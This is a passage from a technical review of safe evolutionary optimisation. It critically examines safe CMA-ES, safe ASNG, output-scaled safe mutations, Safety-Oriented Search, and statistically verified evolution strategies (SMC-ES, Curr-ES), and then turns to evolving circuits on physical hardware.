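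The move was unnecessary because (4.3, 3.4) is also safe. The steepest slope of the robot's safety function within three standard deviations of the parent in each setting is about 9.2. With that value for L, the radius would have been 0.87 and the offspring would have stayed where it was.

The update in step 6 ranks offspring by fitness alone, so an unsafe offspring with good fitness still moves the centre of the Gaussian towards itself, even though it can't have a safe ball of its own.

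### Why the rescaling helps

A single Lipschitz constant has to allow for the steepest direction, so it makes the balls small in every direction. Uchida and colleagues illustrate this with the safety function x₁² + 10x₂², which must not exceed 5 and rises much faster along x₂ than along x₁.

Suppose the Gaussian is centred on (0, 0) and has adapted to be √10 times narrower along x₂ than along x₁. In the rescaled units, the safety function is equally steep in both directions. The rule uses the steepest slope within three standard deviations in each setting. With rescaling, it certifies an ellipse that extends 0.59 along x₁ and 0.19 along x₂. Without rescaling, it would certify a disc of radius 0.25 for the same region. The ellipse has about 1.7 times the disc's area and lets the search take longer steps along x₁, where they are less risky.

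The gain from rescaling depends on how the Gaussian's shape has adapted. In the tests the Gaussian starts out round, so rescaling doesn't help early in a run. Its shape adapts to fitness rather than safety, so it suits the safety function only if the fitness and safety functions are sensitive to the same directions.

### How the algorithm estimates L

The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the measured safety values of the last five generations, in rescaled units. It then searches within three standard deviations of the centre in each setting for the point where the model's prediction is steepest, and uses the slope there as L.

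The estimate of the safe region only needs to be accurate near the current population, because the algorithm makes a new estimate in every generation. With 5 settings, about 99% of draws fall inside the searched box, compared with 95% for 20 settings.

However, the fit can only capture slopes that the tried candidates have revealed. The chosen kernel assumes that safety changes very gradually, with a length scale of 8 standard deviations times the number of settings (40 for 5 settings and 160 for 20). If safety changes sharply between two tried candidates, the model will predict a gentle slope there, and L will be too low.

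Small data sets are another problem. A linear function of 20 settings has 21 unknown coefficients, so ten safe seeds can determine only the part of its slope that lies along the differences between seeds. If those differences point in random directions, that part would be about two-thirds of the true slope on average. With 5 settings, ten seeds are more than enough to fit a linear function.

Two corrections raise L when the estimate may be unreliable. The first multiplies L by 10^(1/N), where N is the number of candidates in the fit, and applies while the algorithm has fewer than five generations of data. With ten seeds, this adds only 26% to L, which would not make up for a missing third of the slope.

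The second correction responds to unsafe evaluations. If a fraction ν of a generation violates a safety limit, the algorithm multiplies L by 10^ν, so one unsafe offspring among eight raises L by 33%. After each generation with no violation, it divides this extra factor by 10^(1/d), where d is the number of settings, until the factor is back to 1. With 5 settings, one safe generation cancels the 33% increase. The extra caution therefore fades quickly, even if the search is still near where the violation occurred.

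### The first step

Safe CMA-ES searches most conservatively at the start of a run. It centres the Gaussian on the fittest safe seed and sets L to at least 100. It then shrinks σ so that about 90% of samples from the Gaussian would fall inside the ball around that seed.

Suppose that x₁ must not exceed 0, the starting seed has x₁ = −3, and σ begins at 2. The safety function changes by 2 per standard deviation, so the correct L is 2 and the ball's radius should be 1.5 standard deviations. With L = 100, the radius is 0.03 standard deviations. In a problem with 5 settings, σ then falls to about 0.02, although σ = 1 would have met the 90% target.

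The effect of the minimum of 100 also depends on the units of measurement. If an engineer records a force in newtons instead of kilonewtons, every margin and slope becomes 1,000 times larger, but the minimum stays at 100. This matters most with a single safe seed, because the algorithm then cannot estimate a slope and uses 100.

Debian's packaged copy of the released code, *safe_cma.py*, keeps this first value of L after shrinking σ. One standard deviation then covers a much shorter distance, so the safety function changes less over it and the old L is far too high. The first generation therefore stays even closer to the seed than the 90% target implies.

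### Test results for safe CMA-ES

Uchida and colleagues tested four functions, each with 5 settings and with 20, where every setting could range from −5 to 5. Lower scores are better, and the best candidate for each function has every setting at 0. The sphere function weights all settings equally. The ellipsoid function gives the last setting a million times the weight of the first, and the reversed ellipsoid reverses the order of the weights. The Rosenbrock function has a curved, narrow valley. They ran each problem 50 times, starting each run with ten safe seeds drawn at random from the safe part of the search space.

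The first test covered the early part of a search, with 1,000 evaluations. Safety and fitness were the same quantity, and a candidate was unsafe if it scored worse than the median of random candidates. The second test ran longer, up to 50,000 evaluations with 5 settings and 200,000 with 20. A candidate was unsafe if x₁ was above 0, so the best candidate lay on the boundary of the safe region.

| Test | Unsafe evaluations by safe CMA-ES | Progress |
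|---|---|---|
| Safety equals fitness, 5 settings | None in more than 75% of runs | Optimised all four functions |
| Safety equals fitness, 20 settings | Some in early generations on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions, then none | Slower than other methods on the sphere, faster on the ellipsoid |
| x₁ at most 0, 5 and 20 settings | Median of zero on every function | Stalled early on the sphere; needed more evaluations on the others, almost twice as many on the reversed ellipsoid with 20 settings |

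The other methods in these tests were ordinary CMA-ES, CMA-ES with an augmented Lagrangian, and CMA-ES with violation avoidance. In the second test, all three kept making unsafe evaluations. Violation avoidance also failed to optimise the reversed ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions. This comparison is good evidence that moving offspring according to measured margins works better than checking the nearest neighbour's label.

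The results show less clearly whether safe CMA-ES could meet the zero-failure standard. If "more than 75%" of 50 runs had no unsafe evaluations, up to 12 may have had at least one. A median of zero unsafe evaluations allows up to 24 such runs.

Uchida and colleagues attribute the early violations with 20 settings to a Gaussian process that was unreliable because it was fitted to too little data. They think the search stalled on the sphere because L was overestimated, which made the first step smaller than necessary. On the ellipsoid with 20 settings, the projection sped up the search because safe candidates were also good ones, so moving an offspring towards them tended to improve its fitness.

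The reversed ellipsoid was hard in the second test because its fitness depends most strongly on x₁, the variable with the safety limit. Runs ended when the score reached 10⁻⁸, which requires x₁ to be within 10⁻⁷ of the boundary, compared with 10⁻⁴ on the ordinary ellipsoid.

### Sensitivity to the correction factors

Further runs of the first test varied the strength of the corrections. On the ellipsoid with 5 settings, safe CMA-ES occasionally made unsafe evaluations when it ran without the correction for small data sets, and it also made some when it used one generation of data instead of five. On the ellipsoid with 20 settings, stronger corrections reduced the number of unsafe evaluations.

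A stronger correction for small data sets slowed the search on the sphere with 20 settings but not on the ellipsoid. Uchida and colleagues conclude that the best strength for this correction depends on the problem.

### Comparison with safe Bayesian optimisation

A third experiment compared safe CMA-ES with SafeOpt and two of its variants. SafeOpt and modified SafeOpt check every point of a grid, and their computing time rose so steeply as the number of settings increased from 2 to 5 that Uchida and colleagues left them out of the main comparison.

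*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) notes a limitation besides computing time: with more than ten parameters, safe methods might struggle to expand the safe region at all, because the points they check are too sparse. Safe CMA-ES does not need a grid of such points.

The remaining competitor, swarm-based SafeOpt, replaces the grid with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of points through the search space, guided by the best places the group has found. It made little progress on the ellipsoid and Rosenbrock functions. Uchida and colleagues explain that its Gaussian process couldn't fit these functions in their original units, whereas safe CMA-ES fits its model in rescaled units. The comparison used only the first safety rule, in which fitness and safety agree.

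### Why the continuous tests were favourable

Both safety rules make it fairly easy to estimate L. In the second test, the safety function is x₁ itself, which has the same slope everywhere, so a slope measured near the seeds is also correct at the boundary.

In the first test, fitter candidates are also safer, so the search moves away from the safety boundary as fitness improves. On the sphere and the two ellipsoids, the slope also becomes gentler towards the best candidate. A slope estimate from recent generations therefore tends to be too high, which slows the search but doesn't make it unsafe.

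Neither test includes the most dangerous combination, in which fitness improves towards a boundary and the safety function gets steeper on the way. An example is a machine that performs better at higher speeds but overheats suddenly above a certain speed. Each estimate of L would come from the flatter part that the search had just left. The small steps of CMA-ES would give some protection, but only if the slope increased gradually compared with the step size, so that the algorithm could detect the increase from one generation to the next.

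Ten random seeds also provide more information than many real projects have. In the first test, they came from half of the search space. An engineer starting from a machine's normal settings, or a clinician starting from one established therapy, would have only one seed or several close together.

### How safe ASNG works

Safe ASNG applies the same idea to bit strings. It builds on the adaptive stochastic natural gradient method (ASNG), which the constraint-handling baseline described earlier also uses. ASNG keeps a probability for each bit and shifts these probabilities towards the better of two new strings. The shifts are larger when recent comparisons point consistently in one direction and smaller when they look like noise.

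The algorithm keeps each probability between 1/d and 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of bits, so with 50 bits the range is 2% to 98%. It can therefore always draw any string, including every unsafe one, so safety depends entirely on what it does with each string before evaluating it.

Uchida and colleagues measure the distance between two strings by the number of bits that differ, known as the Hamming distance. The Lipschitz constant L is then the most that flipping one bit can change the safety function.

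To estimate L, safe ASNG uses least squares to fit a surrogate model that is a weighted sum of Walsh functions. Each Walsh function equals 1 if a chosen group of bits contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Functions of single bits capture each bit's separate effect, and functions of two bits capture interactions between pairs.

The Walsh model can use every string tried so far, whereas safe CMA-ES uses only the last five generations. In a timing test with 10 bits, Walsh models needed about a hundredth of the computing time of Gaussian processes trained on all the data.

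The algorithm then draws 100 strings from its current probabilities, flips each of their bits in turn, and sets L to the largest change in the model's prediction. Until it has tried 10d strings, it multiplies L by 10^(1 − N/10d), where N is the number tried so far. With ten seeds and 50 bits, this makes L about 9.5 times larger, a much stronger correction than the 26% in safe CMA-ES.

Each safe string is the centre of a ball whose radius is the string's margin divided by L, and the algorithm treats every string in the ball as safe. If a new string lies outside all of these balls, the algorithm moves it into the nearest one by flipping bits that differ from those of the central string. It prioritises the flips that make the new string most probable under the current distribution.

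For example, suppose the nearest safe string is 11000 and strings up to one flip away from it count as safe. The algorithm draws 11111, which is three flips away, so it has to change two of the last three bits back to 0. If the current probabilities of a 1 in these three positions are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, it keeps the first of the three bits and changes the other two, giving 11100.

If both strings in a generation end up the same, comparing them gives the algorithm no information, so it moves the second to a different string in the safe region. Unlike safe CMA-ES, it also ranks safe strings above unsafe ones when it updates the probabilities.

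### The cap on L

The algorithm can't use a safe string with a margin below L to certify any of that string's neighbours as safe. If every safe string has a margin below L, the safe region contains only strings the algorithm has already tried, and the search stops.

Safe ASNG caps L at the largest safety margin among its recent safe strings. This gives at least one string a radius of 1 or more, so the algorithm can always try a new string.

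The cap favours progress over safety. Suppose flipping one particular bit can reduce the safety function by 3, and the largest margin among recent strings is 2. The Lipschitz rule with the correct L = 3 would certify no new strings, but Safe ASNG lowers L to 2 and treats every neighbour of the string with margin 2 as safe, including one that may have a safety value of −1.

The benchmarks could not reveal this problem. Both safety functions count ones, so flipping a bit changes the safety value by at most 1, and the smallest positive margin is also 1. The cap therefore never pushed L below its true value in these tests.

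The cap was also needed for the search to succeed in the conflicting setting. The best safe string there has a margin of 0, and a search that moves one flip at a time must reach it from a string with a margin of 1. If a small fitting error makes L equal to 1.01, the radius around that string is 0.99, which blocks the last step. Once the recent strings all have margins of 0 or 1, the cap lowers L to exactly 1 and allows the step.

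An experiment with 25 bits supports this explanation. With the recommended archive of 250 recent safe strings, the search found the best safe string. With an archive of 6,250, it stalled, and some bits that should have become 1 drifted towards 0. Uchida and colleagues attribute the stall to an overestimated L and say the cap prevents a stall at the recommended size. A larger archive would raise the cap by keeping older strings with larger margins for longer.

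### Test results for safe ASNG

Safe ASNG was tested on the same problems as the baseline, with the same seeds and cap on unsafe evaluations. The safety rules either required 1s in the bit string (compatible) or restricted them (conflicting). The strings had 10, 25 or 50 bits, and there were 25 runs per problem. Each run could take up to d³ generations, where d is the number of bits. For 50 bits, that is 125,000 generations, or 250,000 evaluations.

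The tests used four fitness functions. OneMax counts the ones in the string. BinVal reads the string as a binary number in which the last bit is worth most, and reversed BinVal makes the first bit worth most. LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first 0, so a later bit has no effect on fitness until every bit before it is 1.

Uchida and colleagues report that, in the compatible setting, safe ASNG avoided unsafe evaluations, while ASNG with violation avoidance and ASNG with ordinary constraint handling did not. On LeadingOnes with 10 and 25 bits, the other two methods made more and more unsafe evaluations as the run went on. They improved the early bits first and left the later bits, where the safety rule applied, close to random.

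Safe ASNG remained safe on LeadingOnes with 50 bits but reached the limit of 125,000 generations before finding the best string. It found the best safe string in the conflicting setting, where the safety rule allows at most six ones among the last 12 bits. This makes the task shorter, because the best safe string has 44 leading ones instead of 50.

On the other conflicting problems, safe ASNG also found the best safe string while limiting unsafe evaluations. These tests were more demanding than most of those for safe CMA-ES, because the search had to reach the limit and stop there. Progress on OneMax with 50 bits was slow at first, probably because L was too high and the algorithm often moved both new strings to nearly the same place.

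The reported counts of unsafe evaluations are medians, so a count of zero does not rule out unsafe evaluations in some of the 25 runs. Even if all 25 runs on a problem had none, the true proportion of runs with at least one could be as high as 11%.

### Interactions that the Walsh model leaves out

A rule that counts ones suits the surrogate model because each bit contributes separately, so a model that uses only single bits can represent the rule exactly. Uchida and colleagues included pairs of bits in the model for 10-bit and 25-bit strings but used only single bits for 50-bit strings, where including pairs would have increased the number of weights from 51 to 1,276.

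Suppose one bit decides whether a patient receives drug A and another decides whether the patient receives drug B. The safety function is −1 if the patient receives both drugs and 1 otherwise, so flipping one bit can change it by 2. The best single-bit model, fitted to all four combinations, predicts 1.5 for no drugs, 0.5 for either drug alone and −0.5 for both. Flipping a bit changes these predictions by only 1, so the algorithm would estimate L at 1.

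Before any correction, this estimate certifies a distance of one flip for a patient on drug A alone, whose margin is 1, and the dangerous combination of both drugs is one flip away. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that an inadequate surrogate can underestimate L and let unsafe strings into the estimated region, so they added the ranking of safe strings above unsafe ones. But the ranking can help only after a first patient has received both drugs.

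One stated motivation for safe search on bit strings is dose-finding for drug combinations. Drugs in a combination can interact, but the tests include no safety rule in which bits interact, which is a significant gap.

### From test functions to physical trials

Neither algorithm is proven safe, because the Lipschitz rule does not guarantee safety if L is too low. The tests also rely on three assumptions about measurement that would often be false in a physical trial.

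The first assumption is that safety measurements contain no noise. Suppose a candidate's true margin is 0.1 but a sensor reads 0.5. With L = 1, the algorithm draws a ball whose radius is five times too large, because its formula for the radius doesn't allow for measurement error. Noise can also make two nearby candidates appear to differ sharply in safety, which raises L and slows the search.

An engineer could reduce noise by measuring each candidate for longer. *Improving CMA-ES Convergence Speed, Efficiency, and Reliability in Noisy Robot Optimization Problems* (2026) found that short measurements led to fast convergence on poor solutions, while longer ones slowed the search but improved the result. One of the measurement times it tested was 2.5 minutes per candidate. At that rate, the 1,000 evaluations in the first safe CMA-ES test would take about 42 hours, and the 50,000 allowed in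 the second test with 5 settings would take about 87 days.

The second assumption is that an unsafe trial still returns its fitness and safety values, but a trial that ends in a crash may return neither. Both algorithms use the size of a violation to fit their surrogate models, and safe CMA-ES also needs a fitness value to rank the candidate. Both would need modification to learn from trials recorded only as failures.

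The third assumption is that a finite L exists. None does if safety changes abruptly, as it can when a robot's foot loses contact with the ground. In 2024, Uchida and colleagues left discontinuous safety functions to future work.

They also left realistic problems to future work, and the 2026 tests of safe ASNG again used synthetic functions. Kononova, van Stein and colleagues argue in *Benchmarking that Matters* that widely used synthetic tests poorly reflect the structure, constraints and limited information of practical problems. This mismatch matters more than usual for safe search, because an algorithm that performs worse than expected on a real machine may damage it.

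Safe CMA-ES is easy to install through OptunaHub's *SafeCMA Sampler*, last updated in January 2026, which makes it available in Optuna, a tool for automatic tuning. The sampler's example has two settings and requires that x₁ not exceed 0. The user has to provide a function that returns the safety value of each trial. If a formula can supply that value beforehand, the program could check the candidate without risk, but if only a sensor can supply it, the function cannot return it until the trial has taken place.

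Debian's packaged code also differs from the published method in ways that matter for safety. In the paper, violating one safety limit raises L only for that limit, but Debian's version raises L for all of them. It also subtracts every safety value from every threshold, including those of other safety functions. If one limit is 80 degrees and another is 5 newtons, a reading of 60 degrees counts as exceeding the 5, so the code treats a safe candidate as unsafe. Users with several safety functions would need to rescale them first, for example so that every threshold is 0.

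Another difference could make a trial more dangerous. If the user sets bounds on the settings and 100 draws in a row fall outside them, the code draws once more and moves any out-of-range setting to the nearest bound. It does this after the projection and doesn't check safety again. When the Gaussian distribution is tilted, this move can take the candidate out of its safe ball just before the trial.

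## Experiments with evolved control policies in simulators

Uchida and colleagues tested safe CMA-ES and safe ASNG on candidates with at most 20 settings or 50 bits. A robot's control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, is usually much larger. A neural network policy can have thousands of weights, and evolution can change any of them.

The Lipschitz rule requires smaller mutation steps as the number of settings grows. With 10,000 weights, the step size σ must be about a tenth of what the rule allows with 100 settings. The weights also differ in how much they matter. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, point out that a change to a weight just after the inputs affects every later layer, unlike a change near the output. One value of σ can therefore be far too large for some weights and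 too small for others.

A policy's safety also depends on the states it visits, whereas a candidate for a test function has one safety value. The same policy can be safe from one starting position and crash from another, or crash only in a gust of wind. Each trial covers only one starting state and one sequence of disturbances.

Small differences can also build up during a trial. If a mutant steers slightly differently from its parent at the first step, it reaches a slightly different state, where its next action may differ more. After several hundred steps, the robot may be in a state its parent never reached.

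### Scaling mutations by their effect on outputs

Lehman and colleagues wanted to evolve large networks without mutations that wreck what the parent can already do. Their method uses the sensor readings from the parent's own trial, so it needs no extra trials:

1. Record a sample of the readings that the parent receives.
2. For each weight, calculate how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in that weight, and average the size of this response over the readings. This average is the weight's sensitivity.
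3. Draw Gaussian noise for every weight and divide it by that weight's sensitivity.

If the network has several outputs, the method combines their sensitivities by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. A simpler version, which doesn't use gradients, picks a random direction and adjusts the size of the whole mutation until the mutated network's outputs on the recorded readings differ from the parent's by a chosen amount.

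Lehman and colleagues report that the gradient version could evolve networks with hundreds of thousands of connections, or more than a dozen layers, on some tasks where ordinary mutation failed. They call these mutations "safe" because the mutations limit the change in the network's outputs, not because they avoid harm.

Suppose a network with two weights sets a robot's speed, in metres per second, to w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The reading x₁ is 10 whenever the path ahead is clear. The reading x₂, from a drop sensor, is 0.1 on a flat floor and 10 at the top of a staircase. The parent has w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = −0.1, so it drives at 0.99 m/s on the flat floor and stops at the stairs.

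The parent's trial took place entirely on a flat floor, where the sensitivity is 10 for w₁ and 0.1 for w₂. Suppose the random draw is 0.01 for both weights. Ordinary mutation adds 0.01 to each, while the scaled mutation adds 0.001 to w₁ and 0.1 to w₂.

| Controller | w₁ | w₂ | Speed on flat floor | Speed at the stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Ordinary mutant | 0.11 | −0.09 | 1.09 | 0.2 |
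| Scaled mutant, using flat-floor readings | 0.101 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Scaled mutant, using readings from the stairs | 0.101 | −0.099 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The scaled mutant in the third row is more dangerous than the ordinary one. It drives almost exactly like its parent on the flat floor, but it no longer brakes and goes down the stairs at full speed. The method allowed a large change to the weight w₂ because w₂ had almost no effect during the recorded trial.

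Preserving behaviour helps prevent harm if the parent is safe with some margin and the recorded readings include the dangerous situations, as in the last row. Small changes in action must also cause only small changes in risk. If the parent already drives down the stairs, a mutation that preserves its behaviour will produce offspring that do the same.

### Safety-Oriented Search

Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the sensitivities from unsafe states that the robot has already visited. Their algorithm, Safety-Oriented Search, uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train one policy to earn more reward, and at regular intervals runs an evolutionary search for a safer version of that policy. The simulator provides a separate cost signal for unsafe behaviour.

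1. Storage. While reinforcement learning trains the policy, the algorithm stores the visited states that the cost signal marks as unsafe.
2. Mutation. It copies the current policy several times, draws a batch of stored unsafe states and calculates each weight's sensitivity in those states. It then divides Gaussian noise by the sensitivities, with a minimum sensitivity that prevents very large changes to any weight.
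3. Evaluation. It runs the mutants and an unchanged copy of the policy in the simulator and records their average reward and cost.
4. First selection. It keeps the mutants that earn at least as much reward as the unchanged copy at no more cost.
5. Second selection. From these mutants and the unchanged copy, it chooses the policy that breaks a set of written rules least often. Reinforcement learning continues from that policy.

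The scaling controls how much the actions change in unsafe states, but it doesn't favour safer actions. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a small mutation is about as likely to make an action worse as better. The algorithm has to find the improvements by testing the mutants and selecting the better ones.

The second selection uses rules because the cost signal is sparse and gives little information about how a policy behaves when nothing goes wrong. Marchesini and colleagues wrote three rules for navigation. If a hazard is too close in front, the robot must turn or move backward. If hazards are too close in front and on the right, it must turn left or move backward. The third rule mirrors the second for hazards in front and on the left. These rules covered about 98.7% of the unsafe states that the robots visited.

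A policy's violation score for a rule is the share of situations covered by the rule in which the policy breaks it. If a rule covers 1,000 equally sized groups of sensor readings and the policy chooses a forbidden action in 30 of them, the score is 3%. Formal verification tools can calculate bounds guaranteed to contain every output of the policy's network over a range of inputs, but this takes too long to repeat during training. Safety-Oriented Search instead runs a sample of states through the network and uses the lowest and highest outputs as estimated bounds.

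With 60 samples, the estimated score was within 0.5% of the formally calculated one, and each check was more than 73 times faster. Training on one task took a couple of hours, and Marchesini and colleagues estimate that it would have taken more than 48 hours with formal verification. But the faster check gives no guarantee, because the samples can miss an input that triggers a dangerous action.

### Rewards and costs in Safety Gym

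Marchesini and colleagues tested their search on six tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark for reinforcement learning with safety costs, using ten runs per algorithm. They added the search to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety costs, and compared the result with PPO alone and with three methods that try to keep the average cost below a limit: CPO, IPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO.

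PPO earned high rewards by taking unsafe actions. Lagrangian PPO kept to the cost limit most reliably but usually earned very little, and its robots often stood still or drove in circles to avoid collisions. CPO earned more but broke the limit, and IPO gave similar results. PPO with Safety-Oriented Search earned rewards comparable to those of PPO alone, and by the end of training its cost was similar to Lagrangian PPO's.

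The cost limit for the other methods was the cost that Safety-Oriented Search had reached by the end of its training. This makes the rewards easier to compare, but Safety-Oriented Search never had to meet a limit set beforehand. The tests therefore don't show that it would reach a particular level of safety an engineer needed.

In further runs on one task with parts of the algorithm removed, the search gave lower rewards and higher costs than PPO alone, whether it used plain Gaussian mutation or sensitivities calculated from arbitrary states. This supports calculating them from unsafe states and is evidence that preserving outputs in general doesn't reliably reduce harm.

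It is still surprising that these versions did worse than PPO, since the search replaces a policy only with one that scored at least as well on both reward and cost. One possible explanation is that a worse mutant can look better by luck over a limited number of trials. The search also uses trials that PPO alone would have used for learning.

Like violation avoidance, Safety-Oriented Search learns from violations. Its store of unsafe states is empty until the robot enters one, so it can reduce the number of violations but can't prevent the first. Every mutant it evaluates can cause further violations.

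The evidence of safety is much stronger for the final policies than for training. The final policies combined high reward with a lower cost than PPO's. For training, Marchesini and colleagues plot the average cost but don't give the total number of unsafe steps. They assume a simulator is available and leave safe exploration during training to future work, for which they suggest using their rule checks to block unsafe actions.

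### Evolution followed by statistical verification

More recent work adds a test that the final policy must pass. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), traces this research from two earlier algorithms. SNES (2021) combines an evolution strategy with a Bayesian estimate of how likely a policy is to satisfy its safety constraints. SERL (2024) combines evolved neural networks with reinforcement learning to control aircraft that develop faults. The survey also lists two 2026 algorithms that combine evolution with statistical model checking, which tests a policy in randomly drawn scenarios until there is enough evidence that failures are rare.

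*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) distinguishes safe exploration from safe deployment, which means checking the final policy before use. Its method aims at safe deployment and confines failures during learning to a simulator.

To score a policy's safety in one scenario, SMC-ES adds up its violations over all H steps:

C = Σ max(0, c_t), for t from 0 to H − 1

Here c_t is positive if the policy breaks the limit at step t, and larger for a worse violation. One violation can't cancel out against safe steps elsewhere, so C is zero only if every step is safe. The algorithm then works as follows:

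1. It draws many starting states in the simulator and keeps a small representative set of scenarios.
2. An evolution strategy mutates the current policy in opposite pairs, θ + σz and θ − σz, and tests both in the scenarios where the current policy does worst. It moves the policy towards whichever member of each pair did better, using an augmented Lagrangian to charge for violations.
3. If the resulting policy is safe in every scenario in the set, the algorithm tests it in newly drawn scenarios.
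4. If the policy breaks a safety limit or earns less than its promised minimum reward, the algorithm adds the failed scenarios to the set and returns to step 2.
5. If the policy passes the whole test, the algorithm returns it with a certificate.

The certificate states with 99% confidence that the policy fails in at most 1% of scenarios. For a single test to support this claim, the policy must pass at least 459 random scenarios in a row, because a policy that fails 1% of the time would pass them all with probability 0.99^459, or just under 1%.

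Each repeated test gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck, but Curcio and colleagues report that their test requires well over 1,000 successes in a row. A policy that fails more than 1% of the time has less than about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so passing the test would remain strong evidence even after many attempts.

### What SMC-ES achieved

One set of tests used six simulated robots that earn reward for moving fast but must stay below a speed limit, so fitness and safety conflict. The table compares SMC-ES with whichever of eight safe reinforcement learning methods had the fewest violations on each task.

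| Robot | Reward of SMC-ES (verified minimum) | Best other method | Its average violations | Its average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | CPPO-PID | 0 | 6,621 |
| Ant | 3,016 | TRPO-Lag | 3.63 | 3,157 |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO | 3.72 | 3,072 |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP | 5.37 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | PPO-Lag | 0 | 3,025 |
| Swimmer | 158 | PCPO | 17.31 | 60 |

The final policies of SMC-ES passed verification on all six tasks. Two of the other methods also averaged zero violations on one task each, with slightly higher rewards, but their results come from an earlier paper that used far fewer test runs. SMC-ES also has a stricter goal than these methods, which are designed to keep violations below a limit rather than eliminate them.

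Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 existing policies for walking robots, trained with seven reinforcement learning algorithms. They checked only whether the robots stayed out of unsafe states, without requiring a minimum reward, and just six policies passed. Learning a task well therefore doesn't guarantee that failures will be rare, even when the reward includes a bonus for staying upright.

Their humanoid policy earned a verified minimum reward of 12,240 on the task without a speed limit. Its certificate allows the robot to fall in up to 1% of scenarios, so their claim that the policy guarantees the robot never falls, whatever its starting state, is too strong.

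The paper does not report how many violations occurred during training. The number was probably large, since the algorithm tests mutants in the scenarios where the current policy does worst, and each failed verification adds more such scenarios. This method finds a policy's weaknesses efficiently in a simulator, but it would be dangerous on a physical robot. The humanoid run also needed about 10,900 hours of processor time, which up to 1,000 processors completed in 16.6 hours.

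The certificate covers only the policy that the algorithm returns. Any mutant of that policy is untested, even if it differs by a single weight. Curcio and colleagues want to study fine-tuning on physical hardware, but each change to the policy would raise the problem of safe exploration again.

### Expanding a verified region

The second algorithm, Curr-ES, tests how wide a range of starting states a policy can handle. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) first calculate an ellipsoid of starting states from which a simple linear controller is provably safe in a simplified model of the machine. Dong and colleagues list the method as LyEvO, after the Lyapunov functions used in that calculation.

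Curr-ES then evolves a neural network for this region and verifies it in the same way as SMC-ES. Once the network passes, the algorithm stretches the ellipsoid along one axis, retrains the network for the larger region and verifies it again. If it can't find a network that passes, it returns to the last verified one and stops expanding that axis. The algorithm ends when it can't expand any axis further.

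The experiments simulated two machines, a cart that balances a pole and a quadrotor drone. The final verified region was 6.14 times as large as the initial one for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. If these factors refer to volume, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis, because the cart has four state variables and the drone has twelve.

Curcio and colleagues compared the policies with four versions of SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows the estimated percentage of scenarios in which each final policy broke a safety limit.

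| Algorithm | Cart, initial region | Cart, enlarged region | Drone, initial region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curr-ES | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a Lyapunov-based reward | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC correcting the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

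A zero in the table means that no violation occurred in the test, so the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The other rates are high for machines that could injure someone, especially since reward had levelled off for all four versions of SAC by the end of training.

The experiment doesn't show that evolution caused the difference. Curr-ES trains on the failures that verification finds and keeps going until it passes, while the SAC versions trained for a million steps without this feedback. Curr-ES also used up to 1,000 processor cores for 2.5 hours on the cart and 14.3 hours on the drone. SAC used one core for about 4 hours on the cart and 10 hours on the drone. A fairer test of evolution would give SAC the same failed scenarios and computing time.

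Curcio and colleagues again report violations only for final policies. Curr-ES might cause fewer violations during training than SMC-ES because it first trains on starting states from which safe control is possible. But its first neural network has newly initialised weights, so early candidates can fail even from those states. The linear controller would have been a natural safe seed for the search. Later stages start from a policy verified on a smaller region, but they test it and its mutants outside that region.

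### What a simulator can and cannot show

A simulator lets researchers count unsafe evaluations without harming anyone. It can repeat the same scenario for every algorithm and end a run at the first violation to imitate a task that allows no violations. The studies of Safety-Oriented Search, SMC-ES and Curr-ES could have recorded every unsafe evaluation during training with little extra effort. Without those totals, the results don't show which algorithm would do the least damage if it had to learn on a real machine.

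If the whole search takes place in a simulator and only the final policy is used outside it, violations by the final policy matter most, so the results of SMC-ES and Curr-ES are directly relevant. Curcio and colleagues later ran Curr-ES policies on a physical cart and drone.

A certificate from a simulator covers only the kinds of scenarios simulated. Suppose a verified policy fails in 1% of them, but the simulator leaves out wet floors, which the robot meets in 5% of real trials. If the policy always fails on wet floors, its real failure rate is about 6%. More trials in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem. The certificates also cover a fixed number of steps, so they don't rule out a failure that develops later.

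An engineer could also test each new candidate in a simulator before trying it on the real machine. This would screen out many bad candidates, but the test would have to be much stricter than the ones in these studies. Meeting the earlier target of a total risk below 1% over 1,000 physical evaluations limits each candidate's failure rate to about 1 in 100,000. To show this with 99% confidence, each candidate would have to complete about 460,000 simulated scenarios without a failure, and the simulator would have to include everything that could go wrong.

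## Evolution on physical robots, circuits and machines

On a physical machine, an unsafe evaluation can break a part or end the experiment. Researchers who evolve candidates on hardware have mostly dealt with this by adapting the experiment rather than the evolutionary algorithm. They choose hardware that candidates can't damage, fit tethers and automatic cut-offs, or run nearly all of the search in a simulator so that only a few candidates are tested on the machine.

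### A chip that no candidate can damage

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved a circuit on a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can reconfigure by loading new settings into its memory. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any off-chip components.

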